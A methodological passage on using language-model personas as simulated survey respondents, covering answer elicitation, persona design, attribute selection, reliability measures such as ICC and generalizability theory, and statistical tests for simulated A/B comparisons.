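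Aher and colleagues' method relies on token probabilities despite their poor performance, but it works only if the model would actually begin its reply with one of the options. If it would begin with "My answer is" instead, the first-token probabilities are a poor guide to its answer. Bang and colleagues ruled this out for their open models, which put nearly all the probability on the permitted digits. The opening words are not the only problem, though, because when Ahnert and colleagues supplied "My answer is" themselves, agreement in the large models rose only to 0.32. They suggest that chat training prepares models for tasks that resemble restricted choice and leaves their token probabilities poorly matched to human opinion.

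Restricted choice allows only the permitted options, so it blocks refusals and confused replies and makes the data look complete. A small pilot without the restriction will show how often the model would have said something else.

The collection method can reverse a study's conclusion. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, asked four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters 143 questions from the World Values Survey without a persona and compared their average answers with those of several countries. When a Mistral model gave its reasoning first and its answers were drawn randomly, it was fairly close to American opinion, with a mean squared difference of 0.022, compared with 0.009 between Americans and Britons. When it always took the most probable token instead, the difference rose to 0.188, much larger than the 0.069 between Germans and Iranians.

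Libovický recommends drawing dozens of answers per question and asking the model to reason before it gives a score. The evidence for drawing answers is strong, since it reduced the difference from Americans' answers for all four models, with and without reasoning. Reasoning has weaker support, because with drawn answers it helped three of the models but more than doubled the difference for EuroLLM, from 0.059 to 0.125.

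### Semantic similarity rating

Models asked for a rating from 1 to 5 often give a safe one. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (Maier, Rismal and colleagues, 2025), by a team from the consultancy PyMC Labs and from Colgate-Palmolive, reports this problem in market research. The team used 57 surveys in which 9,300 Americans rated how likely they were to buy a new personal care product, and built a simulated consumer for each respondent. When asked for a number, GPT-4o mostly answered 3, while most people had chosen 4 or 5.

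Their alternative, semantic similarity rating, lets the model reply in a sentence or two and converts the text afterwards. A second model turns the reply into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same for five anchor statements, one for each point of the scale. The program then calculates the cosine similarity γ between the reply and each anchor, which is higher when the meanings are closer, and turns the five similarities into probabilities:

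p_r = (γ_r − γ_min) / ((γ_1 − γ_min) + … + (γ_5 − γ_min))

Here γ_min is the lowest of the five similarities. Without subtracting it, the probabilities would be almost equal, because all sentences about buying something are fairly similar. Suppose the reply is "I'd probably buy it" and its similarities to the anchors for 1 to 5 are 0.30, 0.34, 0.40, 0.52 and 0.49. After subtraction they are 0, 0.04, 0.10, 0.22 and 0.19. Dividing by their sum, 0.55, gives probabilities of 0, 0.07, 0.18, 0.40 and 0.35. Maier and colleagues repeat this with six sets of anchors and average the results.

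With GPT-4o, the method raised the similarity between simulated and human distributions from 0.26 to 0.88, where 1 is a perfect match. Part of this gain comes from the formula that converts sentences into ratings, which would spread the ratings over several points of the scale even if every simulated consumer wrote the same sentence. A realistic distribution therefore does not prove that the simulated consumers differ from each other as real ones do.

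The paper's best-known result is that the method "achieves 90% of human test–retest reliability". To get this figure, the researchers correlated the average simulated and human ratings of each product across the 57 products. They then split the human respondents to each survey into random halves, 2,000 times, and correlated the averages of the two halves. The 90% is the first correlation divided by the second. No one took the survey twice, and the figure does not measure how consistently a simulated consumer answers or how well it matches its human counterpart. It is also unaffected by the overall level of the ratings, so a model that rated every product a full point too low would get the same score.

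A simulation can correlate with one half of the human sample more strongly than the two halves correlate with each other, although Maier and colleagues treat the correlation between the halves as the maximum. Both halves contain sampling noise, so they correlate less with each other than either would with the true averages. If the halves correlated at 0.64, a perfect prediction of the true averages would correlate with one half at 0.80, the square root of 0.64, and would score 125% (0.80 divided by 0.64). A score of 100% means that the simulation does as well as another half-sample of people, which is still a useful standard for choosing between products.

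By that standard, simply asking GPT-4o for a number already scored about 80%, despite the unrealistic distribution. A realistic distribution evidently doesn't guarantee a good ranking either. When the researchers removed all demographic details from the Gemini 2.0 Flash prompts, the distributions became very realistic, with a similarity of 0.91, but the score for ranking the products fell from 92% to 50%.

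The method's performance on new surveys is also unknown, as the researchers acknowledge, because they wrote and adjusted the anchors by hand on the same 57 surveys that they used for the test. They tried one other question, about how relevant the product was, with new anchors. Semantic similarity rating scored 82%, while a simpler method, in which the model itself converted its text into a number, scored 91%.

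### A workable routine

Half of the runs should show a rating scale in one direction and half in the reverse. Options without a natural order, such as parties, can be shuffled for each run. The program should store the order with every answer and convert the answer back to the option it stood for. If the prompt contains several questions, their order should vary too, unless the aim is to copy a human survey with a fixed order.

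Asking each question in several wordings is better than asking it in one, and the original wording should be among them if there are human data to compare with. A person has to check that the paraphrases keep the original meaning, because "Do you value your family?" is a different question from "How much does family matter to you?" Five wordings in two orders make ten versions, and reporting the result for each as well as the average lets readers see whether a finding depends on one version. A statistical test can then treat the wordings as a sample of those the researcher might have used.

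In an experiment, each simulated participant should get the same version in the treatment and control conditions, so that differences between versions cancel out. The rest of the format should also stay fixed across conditions, including the labels, layout, number of questions per call and method of collecting answers. If one condition returns digits and the other returns free text that a second model sorts, the difference in results may come entirely from the sorting.

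## Describing the participant

A researcher has at least as many choices in describing the persona as in wording the question. They decide which facts about the person to include, whether to present them as a list, an interview or a story, whether to write "you" or "I", and whether to write the text themselves or have a model do it. *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents* (Kumagae and Kaneko, 2026) used three formats from earlier studies. The table shows a few facts about the Polish woman from the European Social Survey in each format.

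| Format | Persona |
|---|---|
| Interview | "What is your sex?" "Female." "How old are you?" "47." "Where do you live?" "In a small city in Poland." |
| Second person | "You are a woman. You are 47 years old. You live in a small city in Poland." |
| First person | "I am a woman. I am 47 years old. I live in a small city in Poland." |

Kumagae and Kaneko gave each simulated participant one of the three formats at random, shuffled the order of the facts, and kept both the same for all 100 questions. This prevents one format from shaping the whole sample, but it also adds differences between participants that have nothing to do with the people they represent. Running every participant in all three formats takes more runs, but it lets the researcher separate the effect of the format from the effect of the person.

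The simplest persona is a respondent's record copied into a list, as in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (2026). For others, a model turns the record into prose. In *MetaPersona* (2026), a model writes a software developer's career story in the first person and must not answer any of the survey's questions. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) has a model write a second-person description of someone from their survey answers, and forbids it to invent a job, a city or a number of children.

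These rules are needed because a model that fills gaps adds its own assumptions. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) tested this by simulating US presidential elections using personas with increasing amounts of model-written detail. With Llama 3.1 70B, the simulated 2024 electorate moved further left as the detail increased, until every state voted for the Democratic candidate. Simulations of the 2016 and 2020 elections also drifted left, as did other models given the same personas.

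### How the format changes the answers

Lutz, Sen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)*, took prompts from 47 papers and found three common ways of assigning a role. The prompt can tell the model "You are a Hispanic woman", ask it to think of a Hispanic woman, or present her in an interview. They combined these with three ways of conveying race and gender: an ordinary description, labelled categories ("gender: female"), and a title with a surname, such as "Ms. Hernandez". They tested all nine combinations on five open models.

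In one task, the models wrote self-descriptions for 15 combinations of race and gender. Describing the persona through an interview or using a surname reduced the number of words that set a group's texts apart from those of white or male personas, such as "resilience" for Black personas. All the prompts were in English, but OLMo-2-32B wrote 98.8% of its self-descriptions in another language when it was told to think of a Hispanic person, and none when an interview gave the same description.

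The effect on survey answers was much smaller. Lutz and colleagues asked models 100 Pew questions and measured how far the simulated answers were from those of eight real groups. For OLMo-2-7B, the most accurate model, the interview format lowered the average Wasserstein distance from 0.14 to 0.12 when the prompt stated race and gender outright. When the prompt used surnames instead, the distance was 0.14 in every format. Random answers had a distance of 0.25, and those of Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B were even further from the real answers. In 88% of cases, Llama gave a single option a probability above 0.999, though no real group's answers are that uniform.

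The researchers calculated these scores from token probabilities and kept the answer options in one order. Ahnert and colleagues found that token probabilities are a poor guide to the answers of chat-trained models. The interview format is a reasonable default, but the case for it is stronger for free-text answers than for rating scales. Surnames can also suggest things the researcher didn't intend. One model portrayed "Mr. Jeanbaptiste", a name chosen to suggest a Black American, as a history enthusiast from Paris.

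### Averages, rankings and single answers

A change of format can affect some results but not others. Guerra-Solano and Li (2026), in *Persona Non Grata*, distinguish three kinds of instability. They gave five open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, about 5,000 multiple-choice questions on school subjects, social situations and cultural norms. The models answered as 41 personas, such as a lawyer or a young person, under 48 combinations of four persona formats, four task formats and three temperatures.

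Accuracy instability is the average difference between a persona's scores in two settings. Outcome instability measures how much a persona's rank among the others changes, with more weight on settings in which the personas' scores differ widely. Question instability concerns which questions a persona gets right:

question instability = 1 − (number right in every setting) / (number right in at least one setting)

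Suppose a persona answers questions 1 to 7 of a ten-question test correctly in one setting, and questions 4 to 10 in another. It scores 70% both times, so its accuracy instability is 0. But it gets only four questions right both times and all ten right at least once, so its question instability is 0.6.

The real results showed the same contrast. With Qwen2.5-7B, a persona's scores in two settings differed by only 1 percentage point on average, but question instability was 58%. Question instability was almost 100% with the smallest Llama model. That figure looks worse than it is, because the number of questions a persona gets right in every setting can only fall as researchers add settings, and this model guessed a lot (its average score was 35%). The task format, including whether the model had to explain its answer, caused more instability than the persona format or the temperature. For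 all five models, moving from a stable setting to an unstable one also changed which personas did best and worst.

The distinction also applies to opinion surveys, but the figures don't, because they come from small models answering questions that have correct answers. A survey average can stay the same in every format while the ranking of groups changes, or while individual participants change their answers in ways that cancel out. A researcher who wants to compare older and younger people should therefore check that comparison, and not only the average, in several formats.

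### How much the attributes can explain

Whatever its format, a persona description gives the model only the information in its attributes. Hu and Collier (2024), in *Quantifying the Persona Effect in LLM Simulations*, measured how well people's characteristics predict their judgements. They used ten datasets in which people had judged texts for qualities such as toxicity, politeness or irony, and fitted a regression that allowed for differences between the texts. The characteristics explained at most 10.6% of the variance, and less than 5% in seven of the ten datasets. At 10%, the regression's predictions would correlate with people's judgements at only about 0.32, the square root of 0.10. By contrast, characteristics that included attitudes and behaviour explained 72% of the variance in votes in the 2012 US presidential election.

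Hu and Collier then turned the characteristics into personas for 21 questions from the election survey. The models explained more variance on questions where the regression explained more. The best model, a version of Tulu-2-70B, explained 81% as much variance as the regression. Where the regression explained less than 10%, the models often explained none. Reordering or paraphrasing the characteristics made little difference.

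These models date from 2023, and the regression isn't a strict ceiling, because it ignores combinations of characteristics that a better model might use. But before running a simulation, a researcher with answers from a few hundred people can easily use a regression to check whether the planned attributes predict those answers at all. If they don't, a persona made from them will add little, and any large differences between the simulated groups probably come from the model.

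### Simulated publics that are too consistent

Models can also rely too heavily on the attributes. Bang and colleagues built personas from age, gender, race, education, party and ideology, and compared the personas' answers with real respondents' answers to three US surveys. Most people's views on unrelated issues, such as climate policy and health care for veterans, are only loosely connected. The political scientist Philip Converse argued in 1964 that consistent ideologies occur mainly among people who follow politics closely.

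In the simulated public, answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among real people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variance. Opinions within each party were also too uniform. GPT-6.1-Sol had the most extreme results, but it answered all the questions in one call, which may have made its answers more consistent.

Suchecki and Florès found the same problem in 28 European countries, with personas based on personal values instead of party. On a common scale, the persona accounted for 3.2 times as much variance in Gemini's answers as in people's, and 2.4 times as much in GPT-5-mini's. The models relied on a few attributes, usually those closest in meaning to the question. Removing the three most influential attributes roughly halved the variance that the persona explained. When the researchers removed only the most influential one, the next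 most influential took its place on 13 of the 15 questions.

### Why more randomness does not help

Researchers often try to make simulated answers less strongly correlated by raising the temperature, telling the model to hold mixed views, or adding a backstory. All three can lower the correlations, but so can random noise. Suppose that simulated people's stable views on two issues correlate at 0.6, while real people's answers correlate at 0.3. If half the variance in each simulated answer is random, the correlation between the answers falls to 0.6 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 0.3. This matches the human figure, but the underlying views still correlate at 0.6, and many answers will change when researchers repeat the questions.

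Bang and colleagues tested for this by applying the temperature formula with T = 0.05, which sharpened the answers so that each simulated person almost always gave the most probable one. The table shows their results for Qwen3.8-27B on one survey, after they adjusted the answers to match the real totals within each party. Before sharpening, the mixed-views and backstory personas used the temperature adjustment that had worked best on separate data. All figures are relative to people, so 1 is ideal.

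| Persona | Correlation between issues | Reliability | Correlation, sharpened | Reliability, sharpened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics and politics only | 1.21 | 0.52 | 1.66 | 0.94 |
| Same, with higher temperature | 0.86 | 0.34 | as above | as above |
| Instruction to hold mixed views | 1.06 | 0.44 | 1.59 | 0.93 |
| First-person backstory | 0.86 | 0.33 | 1.86 | 0.95 |
| Model-written life story | 1.02 | 0.43 | 1.65 | 0.99 |
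| Latent-predisposition persona | – | – | 1.10 | 0.95 |

The correlations looked realistic only while the answers were much less stable than people's, and became too strong again once the answers were as stable as people's. A likely reason is that none of these additions specifies on which issues a particular person departs from the party line. The instruction mentions only that people hold mixed views, and the life stories left out political issues by design. The model therefore spreads its probability over more options, and each draw departs from the party line in a different way. Gemma's answers, by contrast, stayed fairly stable under all four remedies, but their correlations were still 1.7 to 2 times the human level.

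The last row of the table shows the researchers' own method, which writes lasting differences into the persona. Each simulated person receives a random level of political engagement and random ratings of six values, such as tradition and security. For each issue, the persona also describes the person as more liberal than people with similar politics, more conservative than them, or about the same. Simulated people with low engagement differ from people with similar politics on about 81% of issues, those with medium engagement on 52%, and those with high engagement on none. The researchers then sharpen the answers and adjust them to published survey totals.

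When persona types were compared at the same reliability, 90% of the human level, latent-predisposition personas reproduced the human correlations best in all six combinations of three surveys and two open models. Prompt length alone doesn't explain the gain, since similarly long descriptions of hobbies and routines did clearly worse.

The errors were still larger than those between two samples of real people. Gemma's simulated people became too stable, and their answers crossed the midpoint of the scale in only 0.4% of cases, far less often than real people's. With GPT-6.1-Sol, the method helped when the researchers adjusted the answers to match overall totals, but not when they used totals for each party. Simulated people also overreacted to news. A news-style introduction moved real people's answers on its topic by 0.10 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.64 for ordinary Qwen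 personas and 0.39 to 0.48 for the new personas.

The method also requires researchers to name every issue in advance, and Bang and colleagues tried it only on US politics. The method can make the structure of a simulated public more realistic, but because the predispositions are random, it can't predict what any real person thinks.

### Flattened groups

Answers also lose variety when the persona consists of a single identity. In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) collected free-text answers from 3,200 people and four models from 2023. The study covered 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some questions asked what life in America is like for the group, and others were about subjects such as immigration. On nearly every measure, the simulated members of a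 group varied less than the real ones. When the researchers sorted the answers into five categories, 100 answers from GPT-4 tended to fall into only three.

Wang and colleagues also asked people to answer as members of groups to which they did not belong. For some groups, the simulated answers resembled these imitations more than the answers of real members, most consistently for non-binary people and people with impaired vision. Answering a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned not being able to see the crowds at the border. The researchers attribute this resemblance to the fact that training text rarely identifies its author's group, and text that does name a group is often written by people outside it. They attribute the lack of variety in the simulated answers to training that rewards the most likely continuation, at the expense of less common views.

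The remedies tested helped only partly. Names associated with Black Americans usually brought the models' answers closer to those of Black Americans than the label "Black" did, but names associated with white Americans helped less. At a temperature of 1.4, GPT-4 produced nonsense, and its answers still varied less than people's on three of four measures. Researchers who only want a wide range of reactions, to find problems with a product for instance, may not need demographic identities. In most of the models, random personas with details such as pets and favourite meals produced the widest range.

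More recent models have related problems. Kumagae and Kaneko gave simulated Americans the same attributes as real ones and compared the two groups' complete sets of answers to 100 questions. With all six models in their main test, including GPT-5.4-nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, some real people's answers were much further from those of the nearest simulated person than they would have been from those of the nearest person in another human sample. Three of the models produced simulated people who clustered around typical sets of answers. On an election survey, the other three produced some combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent. Stronger models and more reasoning increased the clustering, so a better model won't necessarily restore the missing variety.

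### Choosing the attributes

Adding every available fact is risky. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (Fröhling, Rupprecht and colleagues, 2026) compared several ways of choosing five attributes for each question, using six open models and 20 questions from each of four German and American surveys. Choosing the five attributes that correlated most strongly with people's answers to the question worked best. Personas helped most on questions that divided people.

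Asking a model to choose the attributes worked less well, and its choices changed between runs. Even with Llama-3.3-70B, the most frequent choice for a question appeared in only 58% of runs on average. The comparison slightly favoured the correlations, because they came from people's answers to the question the simulation had to predict, while the models saw only the wording of the questions. Researchers without such answers can look for links between attributes and answers in an earlier survey or in published research.

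Each attribute should have a stated link of this kind. In a study of climate opinion, a researcher might include political orientation because an earlier survey connects the two, and leave out household size if nothing connects it to climate opinion. Fröhling and colleagues cite tests in which irrelevant details, such as names and favourite colours, lowered performance by up to 30 percentage points on tasks with correct answers. *Principled Personas* (2025) proposes that such details should make no difference, and judges a model by the irrelevant persona that affects it most. Survey researchers can test for this by adding a favourite colour to some personas and checking whether the answers change.

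An attribute can also be too close to the question. If the persona mentions strong trust in the police and the question is about trust in the courts, the model may carry the answer over. Fröhling and colleagues excluded variants of the target question for this reason, and Suchecki and Florès's results suggest closely related questions also need care.

A researcher can measure the effect of one attribute by comparing the model's answers to prompts that differ only in that attribute. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) uses this method to test whether the effect of an attribute given alone still holds in a more detailed persona. Attributes can interact, so the comparison should use the full persona planned for the study.

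The list of attributes should be final before the researcher sees any simulated answers. Ten candidate attributes can be combined into 1,023 personas, and some of them will match the human data by chance. The plan should give the wording, order and format of each attribute, the evidence for its link to the question, and a rule for missing values. Leaving out a missing fact is safer than letting a model invent one. If a model writes the personas, it should write each one once, before data collection. Someone can then check the text against the person's record and save it, so that every question and condition uses the same description.

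## Measuring how repeatable the answers are

Once a researcher has chosen the model, wordings and personas, a pilot can show how much the answers would change if someone ran the study again. The researcher can first resend the identical prompt, then reword the question, then repeat everything some days later. This order makes sense because each step adds a source of variation that the previous one leaves out. With 50 personas, five wordings and two runs of each, one question takes 500 calls, and repeating it all a week later takes another 500.

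### Repeating the identical prompt

The standard deviation of one persona's answers across runs is the easiest measure to interpret, because it is in scale points. A persona that answers 3, 4, 4 and 5 has a standard deviation of 0.8. For a whole sample, the researcher averages the personas' variances and takes the square root.

Options without a numerical order, such as parties, need different measures. One is exact agreement, the share of pairs of runs that return the same option. Another is entropy, divided by its maximum so that it runs from 0 (always the same option) to 1 (every option equally often). With two options, a persona that picks the same one in four runs out of five scores 0.72. *Are Economists Always More Introverted?* (Reusens, Baesens and Jurgens, 2025) used this entropy measure on questionnaires, essays, social media posts and chats. With Llama-3.3-70B, happy and sad personas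 scored 0.07 for happiness, while personas with a political stance scored 0.40 for politics. The political score probably overstates the inconsistency, because neutral texts were counted as inconsistent, and a chat about someone's free time may not reveal their politics.

None of these measures shows whether the noise is large compared with the differences between personas. The test–retest correlation does, by correlating the personas' answers in one run with their answers in another. It ignores shifts that affect everyone, though. If four personas answer 1, 2, 3 and 4 in the first run and 2, 3, 4 and 5 in the second, the correlation is a perfect 1, although every answer has changed. The intraclass correlation, or ICC, counts such a shift as disagreement. In its simplest form, which treats all runs as interchangeable, it is

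ICC(1) = variance between personas / (variance between personas + variance between runs of the same persona)

For the four personas above, it is 0.74.

Suchecki and Florès found an average ICC(1) of 0.825 over their 15 questions with GPT-5-mini. The persona explained 73% of the variance in GPT-5-mini's answers but only 19% in people's, and part of that gap could arise because people's answers are noisier. To check this, the researchers divided each share by the reliability of the answers, which gives the share of the stable variance that the persona explains. This was 88% for GPT-5-mini. They had no retest data for the real respondents, so they tried a range of reliabilities. At 0.7, the human share rose only to 27%. To close the gap, human reliability would have to be about 0.22, meaning that more than three-quarters of the variance in people's answers was noise.

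Averages over many answers are much steadier than single answers. *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* (2026) covers 50 models that answered some questionnaire items twice. For three items with identical prompts, only 70.5% of the answer pairs matched, and the correlation was 0.55. For each model's average over 35 repeated items, the correlation was 0.915. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), the correlations between runs were 0.965 or more, but these are also for models' scores on whole scales, not for single answers. A study should therefore report reliability for the quantity it will use, because high reliability for a 35-item average is weak evidence that the answer to a single question is repeatable.

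### The same noise can give different coefficients

The ICC also depends on which personas the researcher includes. If the run noise has a variance of 0.18 and the variance between personas is 0.30, the ICC is 0.63. Adding extreme personas could raise the variance between personas to 1.62, and the ICC would then be 0.90 with the same run noise.

*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) uses simulated data on a language model that marks short answers to show that a standard reliability coefficient depends on how much the answers differ in quality. The coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, while the model's error rate stayed at 4.7%. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports a similar contrast in real data on how many brands models mention when asked for recommendations. With five runs each, reliability was 0.96 across 250 different questions but 0.27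 across five versions of one question, with a confidence interval from 0 to 0.52.

The conventional labels for the ICC, which *Elder-Sim* (2026) uses in its tests of simulated elderly people, hide this problem. An ICC of 0.90 or more is labelled excellent, 0.75 to 0.89 good, 0.50 to 0.74 moderate, and anything lower poor. A model that is too noisy to distinguish one moderate voter from another could still be rated "excellent" if the persona set contains only committed activists from both sides. Reports should therefore give the standard deviation across runs and the spread of the personas' average answers alongside the ICC.

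### Splitting the variance by source

Changing the wording adds another source of variation, which a single ICC can't separate from random sampling. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues developed for psychological tests, estimates a separate variance for each source and uses these estimates to predict how reliable the answers would be with more or fewer wordings or runs.

The following figures are invented. Simulated participants answer a question about climate worry in several wordings, with several runs of each. The analysis finds three variances:

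- Persona, 0.30: lasting differences between the personas, averaged over all wordings.
- Persona-by-wording, 0.12: changes of wording that affect personas differently, so that one persona sounds more worried in the first version and another in the second.
- Run noise, 0.18: differences between runs of the identical prompt.

If each persona's score is its average over n_w wordings with n_r runs each, its reliability is

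G = 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.12 / n_w + 0.18 / (n_w × n_r))

| Wordings | Runs of each | Calls per persona | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0.68 |
| 1 | unlimited | unlimited | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1 | 5 | 0.83 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 | 0.88 |
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 0.91 |

Ten calls give a much more reliable answer when spread over five wordings than when they all use one. Repeating a prompt reduces only the run noise, so even an unlimited number of runs of one wording would be less reliable than a single run of each of five. Using ten wordings with one run each is the most reliable option, but a pilot needs at least two runs per wording to separate the persona-by-wording variance from the run noise.

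A researcher who tests only one wording can't tell persona-by-wording differences from lasting differences between personas. The ICC from repeated runs would be (0.30 + 0.12) / (0.30 + 0.12 + 0.18), or 0.70, while the reliability across wordings is only 0.50. The gap can be widest at temperature 0, where repeated runs may agree almost perfectly, even though PERSIST showed that a new question order still changes the answers.

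Standard software for mixed models can estimate the variances. In the R package lme4, the formula is `answer ~ 1 + (1|persona) + (1|wording) + (1|persona:wording)`, and the residual variance is the variation between repeated runs. All the wordings have to measure the same thing, because the analysis would treat a real difference in meaning as error.

For the number of runs, Żatuchin gives a rule of thumb: four times the run noise, divided by the variance between the things under comparison. This number brings reliability to 0.80 when run noise is the only source of error. An earlier version of the paper recommended fixed numbers of runs. Żatuchin withdrew them after finding that they rested on the output of a synthetic data generator in the analysis code, so a pilot has to supply the variances. (Żatuchin's company, Rankfor.AI, uses the method in a commercial product.)

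### Shifts that affect every persona

The formula for G leaves out any effect of wording that shifts every persona's answer equally. If every persona sounds half a point more worried with one wording than with another, the differences between personas stay the same, and so does G. But the average moves by half a point, which matters a great deal to anyone reporting how worried the public is.

Suppose that these common shifts have a variance of 0.05 in the invented example, and that the researcher asks 1,000 personas one question in one wording. A standard error based only on the spread of the answers would be about 0.02 points. Including the uncertainty about the wording raises it to 0.22, and adding more personas would barely reduce it. Using five wordings would reduce it to 0.10.

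*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) examines this problem in models that grade or label texts. In two applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than those that accounted for choices such as the prompt and the grading model. In simulations, ordinary 95% confidence intervals missed the true value more often as the sample grew, because they narrowed around an average that the wording had shifted.

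Wording isn't always the main source of error. When models judged whether chatbot replies were safe, the choice of judge model accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall result, and the shared effect of wording for less than 0.5%. Using three wordings and three judges reduced the standard error by 49% but took nine times as many model calls as the original design. Five wordings, three judges and eight repeats reduced it by only another 5% and took 120 times as many calls as the original. Messing therefore recommends a small pilot that varies everything the researcher might plausibly have chosen differently. He treats wordings as a sample from a larger set but models as deliberate choices, so a simulation with three models should report results for each one as well as the average.

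### Comparing two messages

Marketing researchers use simulated consumers for A/B tests, which compare two versions of a message. Using the same question wording for both versions cancels out many of the shifts in answers that the question wording causes. It doesn't cancel shifts caused by the wording of the messages themselves, because each message has its own set of possible wordings.

In May 2026, Helm and Priebe tested this with 100 simulated shoppers and ten models (*When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*). Each shopper read a sentence from a customer, such as "I'd like to buy a pair of sneakers", and answered yes or no to whether the product would interest them. The sentence had 50 wordings for sneakers and 25 for boots.

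Researchers often analyse such data with the sign test, which counts how many personas prefer each message and treats the personas as independent. But all the personas run on the same model, so a sentence that happens to get more yeses from one persona tends to get more from the others too. To measure the effect of this, Helm and Priebe compared sneakers with sneakers, using different wordings on each side. At the usual 5% level, a sound test should find a difference in about 5% of these comparisons. With 50 personas, five wordings and five runs, the sign test found one in 35% to 71% of them for nine of the ten models; the tenth model always said yes. The Wilcoxon signed-rank test also gave far too many false alarms.

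Their alternative treats the wordings as the independent units. The researcher pairs each wording of message A with one of message B, and for each pair averages the difference in yes answers over all personas and runs. The result is the average of these differences across pairs. If the messages are equally appealing, each pair's difference could just as easily have had the opposite sign. A program therefore flips the signs at random many times and recalculates the average each time. The p-value is the share of these recalculated averages that are at least as far from zero as the original one.

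For example, six pairs might give differences of 0.10, 0.06, 0.12, −0.02, 0.08 and 0.05, which average 0.065. Of the 64 possible patterns of plus and minus signs, four give an average at least that far from zero, so p = 4/64, or 0.06. If the one negative difference had been positive, only two patterns would qualify, and p would be 0.03.

Five pairs have only 32 sign patterns, however many personas are used, so a test that lists every pattern can't give a p-value below 2/32, or about 0.06. A test at the 5% level therefore needs at least six pairs, and preferably many more. The pairs should be fixed before anyone sees the answers, because a different pairing can change the p-value.

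In the sneaker-against-sneaker comparisons, the new test gave false positives 2% to 7% of the time in the same design. More wordings also made real differences easier to find. With 50 personas, the 14-billion-parameter Mistral model showed a significant difference between sneakers and boots in 49% of samples with five wordings and 20 runs, and in all samples with 20 wordings and five runs, for the same number of calls. Some of the gain arises because five wordings allow few sign patterns, but the advice to use calls for more wordings before more repeats agrees with the worked example above.

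A valid test still supports a conclusion about only the model tested. The 8-billion-parameter models from the Mistral and Qwen families gave different results for which product the simulated shoppers preferred.

### Repeating the survey days later

Repeating the runs later can also reveal changes a provider has made to a hosted model. Żatuchin suggests comparing the answers from the two periods with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between their cumulative distributions. The repeated runs within each period show how much change to expect from noise alone.

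*Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026), from the blog of a German research network, summarises a large study of this kind. Steffen Jahn and colleagues repeated a survey on plant-based meat alternatives in three weekly waves. They generated 21 synthetic datasets with ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and collected three human samples through the online panel Prolific, totalling 11,648 observations on 123 variables. The table shows the average pass rate in their checks of consistency between waves.

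| Source of the answers | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| One prompt that requests a whole batch of respondents | 0.59 |
| Respondents generated one after another | 0.75 |
| A varied set of personas first, then a larger sample built from them | 0.86 |
| People | 0.87 |

With the most elaborate method, the synthetic samples' answers were almost as repeatable as the human samples' answers. Agreement with people improved much less, and averaged below 0.50 in nearly all synthetic conditions. Judged by repeatability alone, the most elaborate method would have seemed almost as good as a new human sample.

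Stability also varied by kind of result, which the overall pass rate doesn't show. Demographics and broad preferences were fairly stable, but product opinions, multi-question scales, and relationships between variables were much less so. A researcher who wants to know how health concerns relate to buying meat substitutes should check the stability of that relationship directly.

### Repeatable answers that differ from people's

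In *Plausible but Not Valid*, Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026) gave 37 language models the Lithuanian employee survey they also used to test decision models. Its 68 questions cover attitudes to change, engagement and performance at work. The models answered as 100 of the 263 real respondents, each described by 11 facts such as age, education and role.

The researchers repeated the survey 20 times on 31 of the models, using 30 of the profiles. The ICC(1) for scale averages ranged from 0.52 to 0.93, with a median of 0.87, and 23 models scored at least 0.78, a published figure for people. These results are much better than those of Bang and colleagues, who found that common remedies for stereotyped answers left Qwen at 33% to 59% of human reliability. But the retest used only one wording. Switching the questionnaire from Lithuanian to English changed the average answer to a question by 0.26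 points, compared with 0.05 between two identical runs.

Highly repeatable answers were not always realistic. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were among the most repeatable models, with ICCs of 0.93, but were among the four that least resembled people overall.

The resemblance was poor partly because the models used too little of the scale. A typical simulated employee's answers had a standard deviation of 0.79 points across questions, compared with 1.19 for a real employee's. The models chose the midpoint more often than people did and the ends of the scale less often.

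The answers were also too coherent, which flatters Cronbach's alpha. For k questions with an average correlation of r, the standardised version of alpha is

α = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With six questions, an average correlation of 0.4 gives an alpha of 0.80, and 0.6 gives 0.90. *Elder-Sim* would label the first good and the second excellent. But if real people's answers correlate at 0.4, the higher alpha is an error. In the Lithuanian study, alpha was higher than in the human data in 79% of the combinations of model and subscale. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė attribute this to the narrow range of the answers, but that can't be the whole explanation, because halving every answer's distance from the midpoint leaves alpha unchanged. The answers must also correlate more strongly than people's do. In support of this, 67% of the pairs of subscales within a questionnaire were too similar to count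 as separate by a standard criterion, compared with 33% in the human data. The researchers suspect that a model settles on a general impression, such as "hardworking", and applies it to every question.

The researchers also changed one fact in each profile and reran the survey. The table compares the average change in the answers with the difference between the corresponding groups of real employees, both in human standard deviations.

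| Changed fact | Change in simulated answers | Difference between real groups |
|---|---|---|
| Manager or not | 0.49 | 0.46 |
| University or secondary education | 0.33 | 0.44 |
| Woman or man | 0.06 | none detectable |

For role and education, the differences in the models' answers were nearly always in the same direction as the human differences, and on average they were no larger. The human difference for education is uncertain because only 15 respondents had no more than secondary education.

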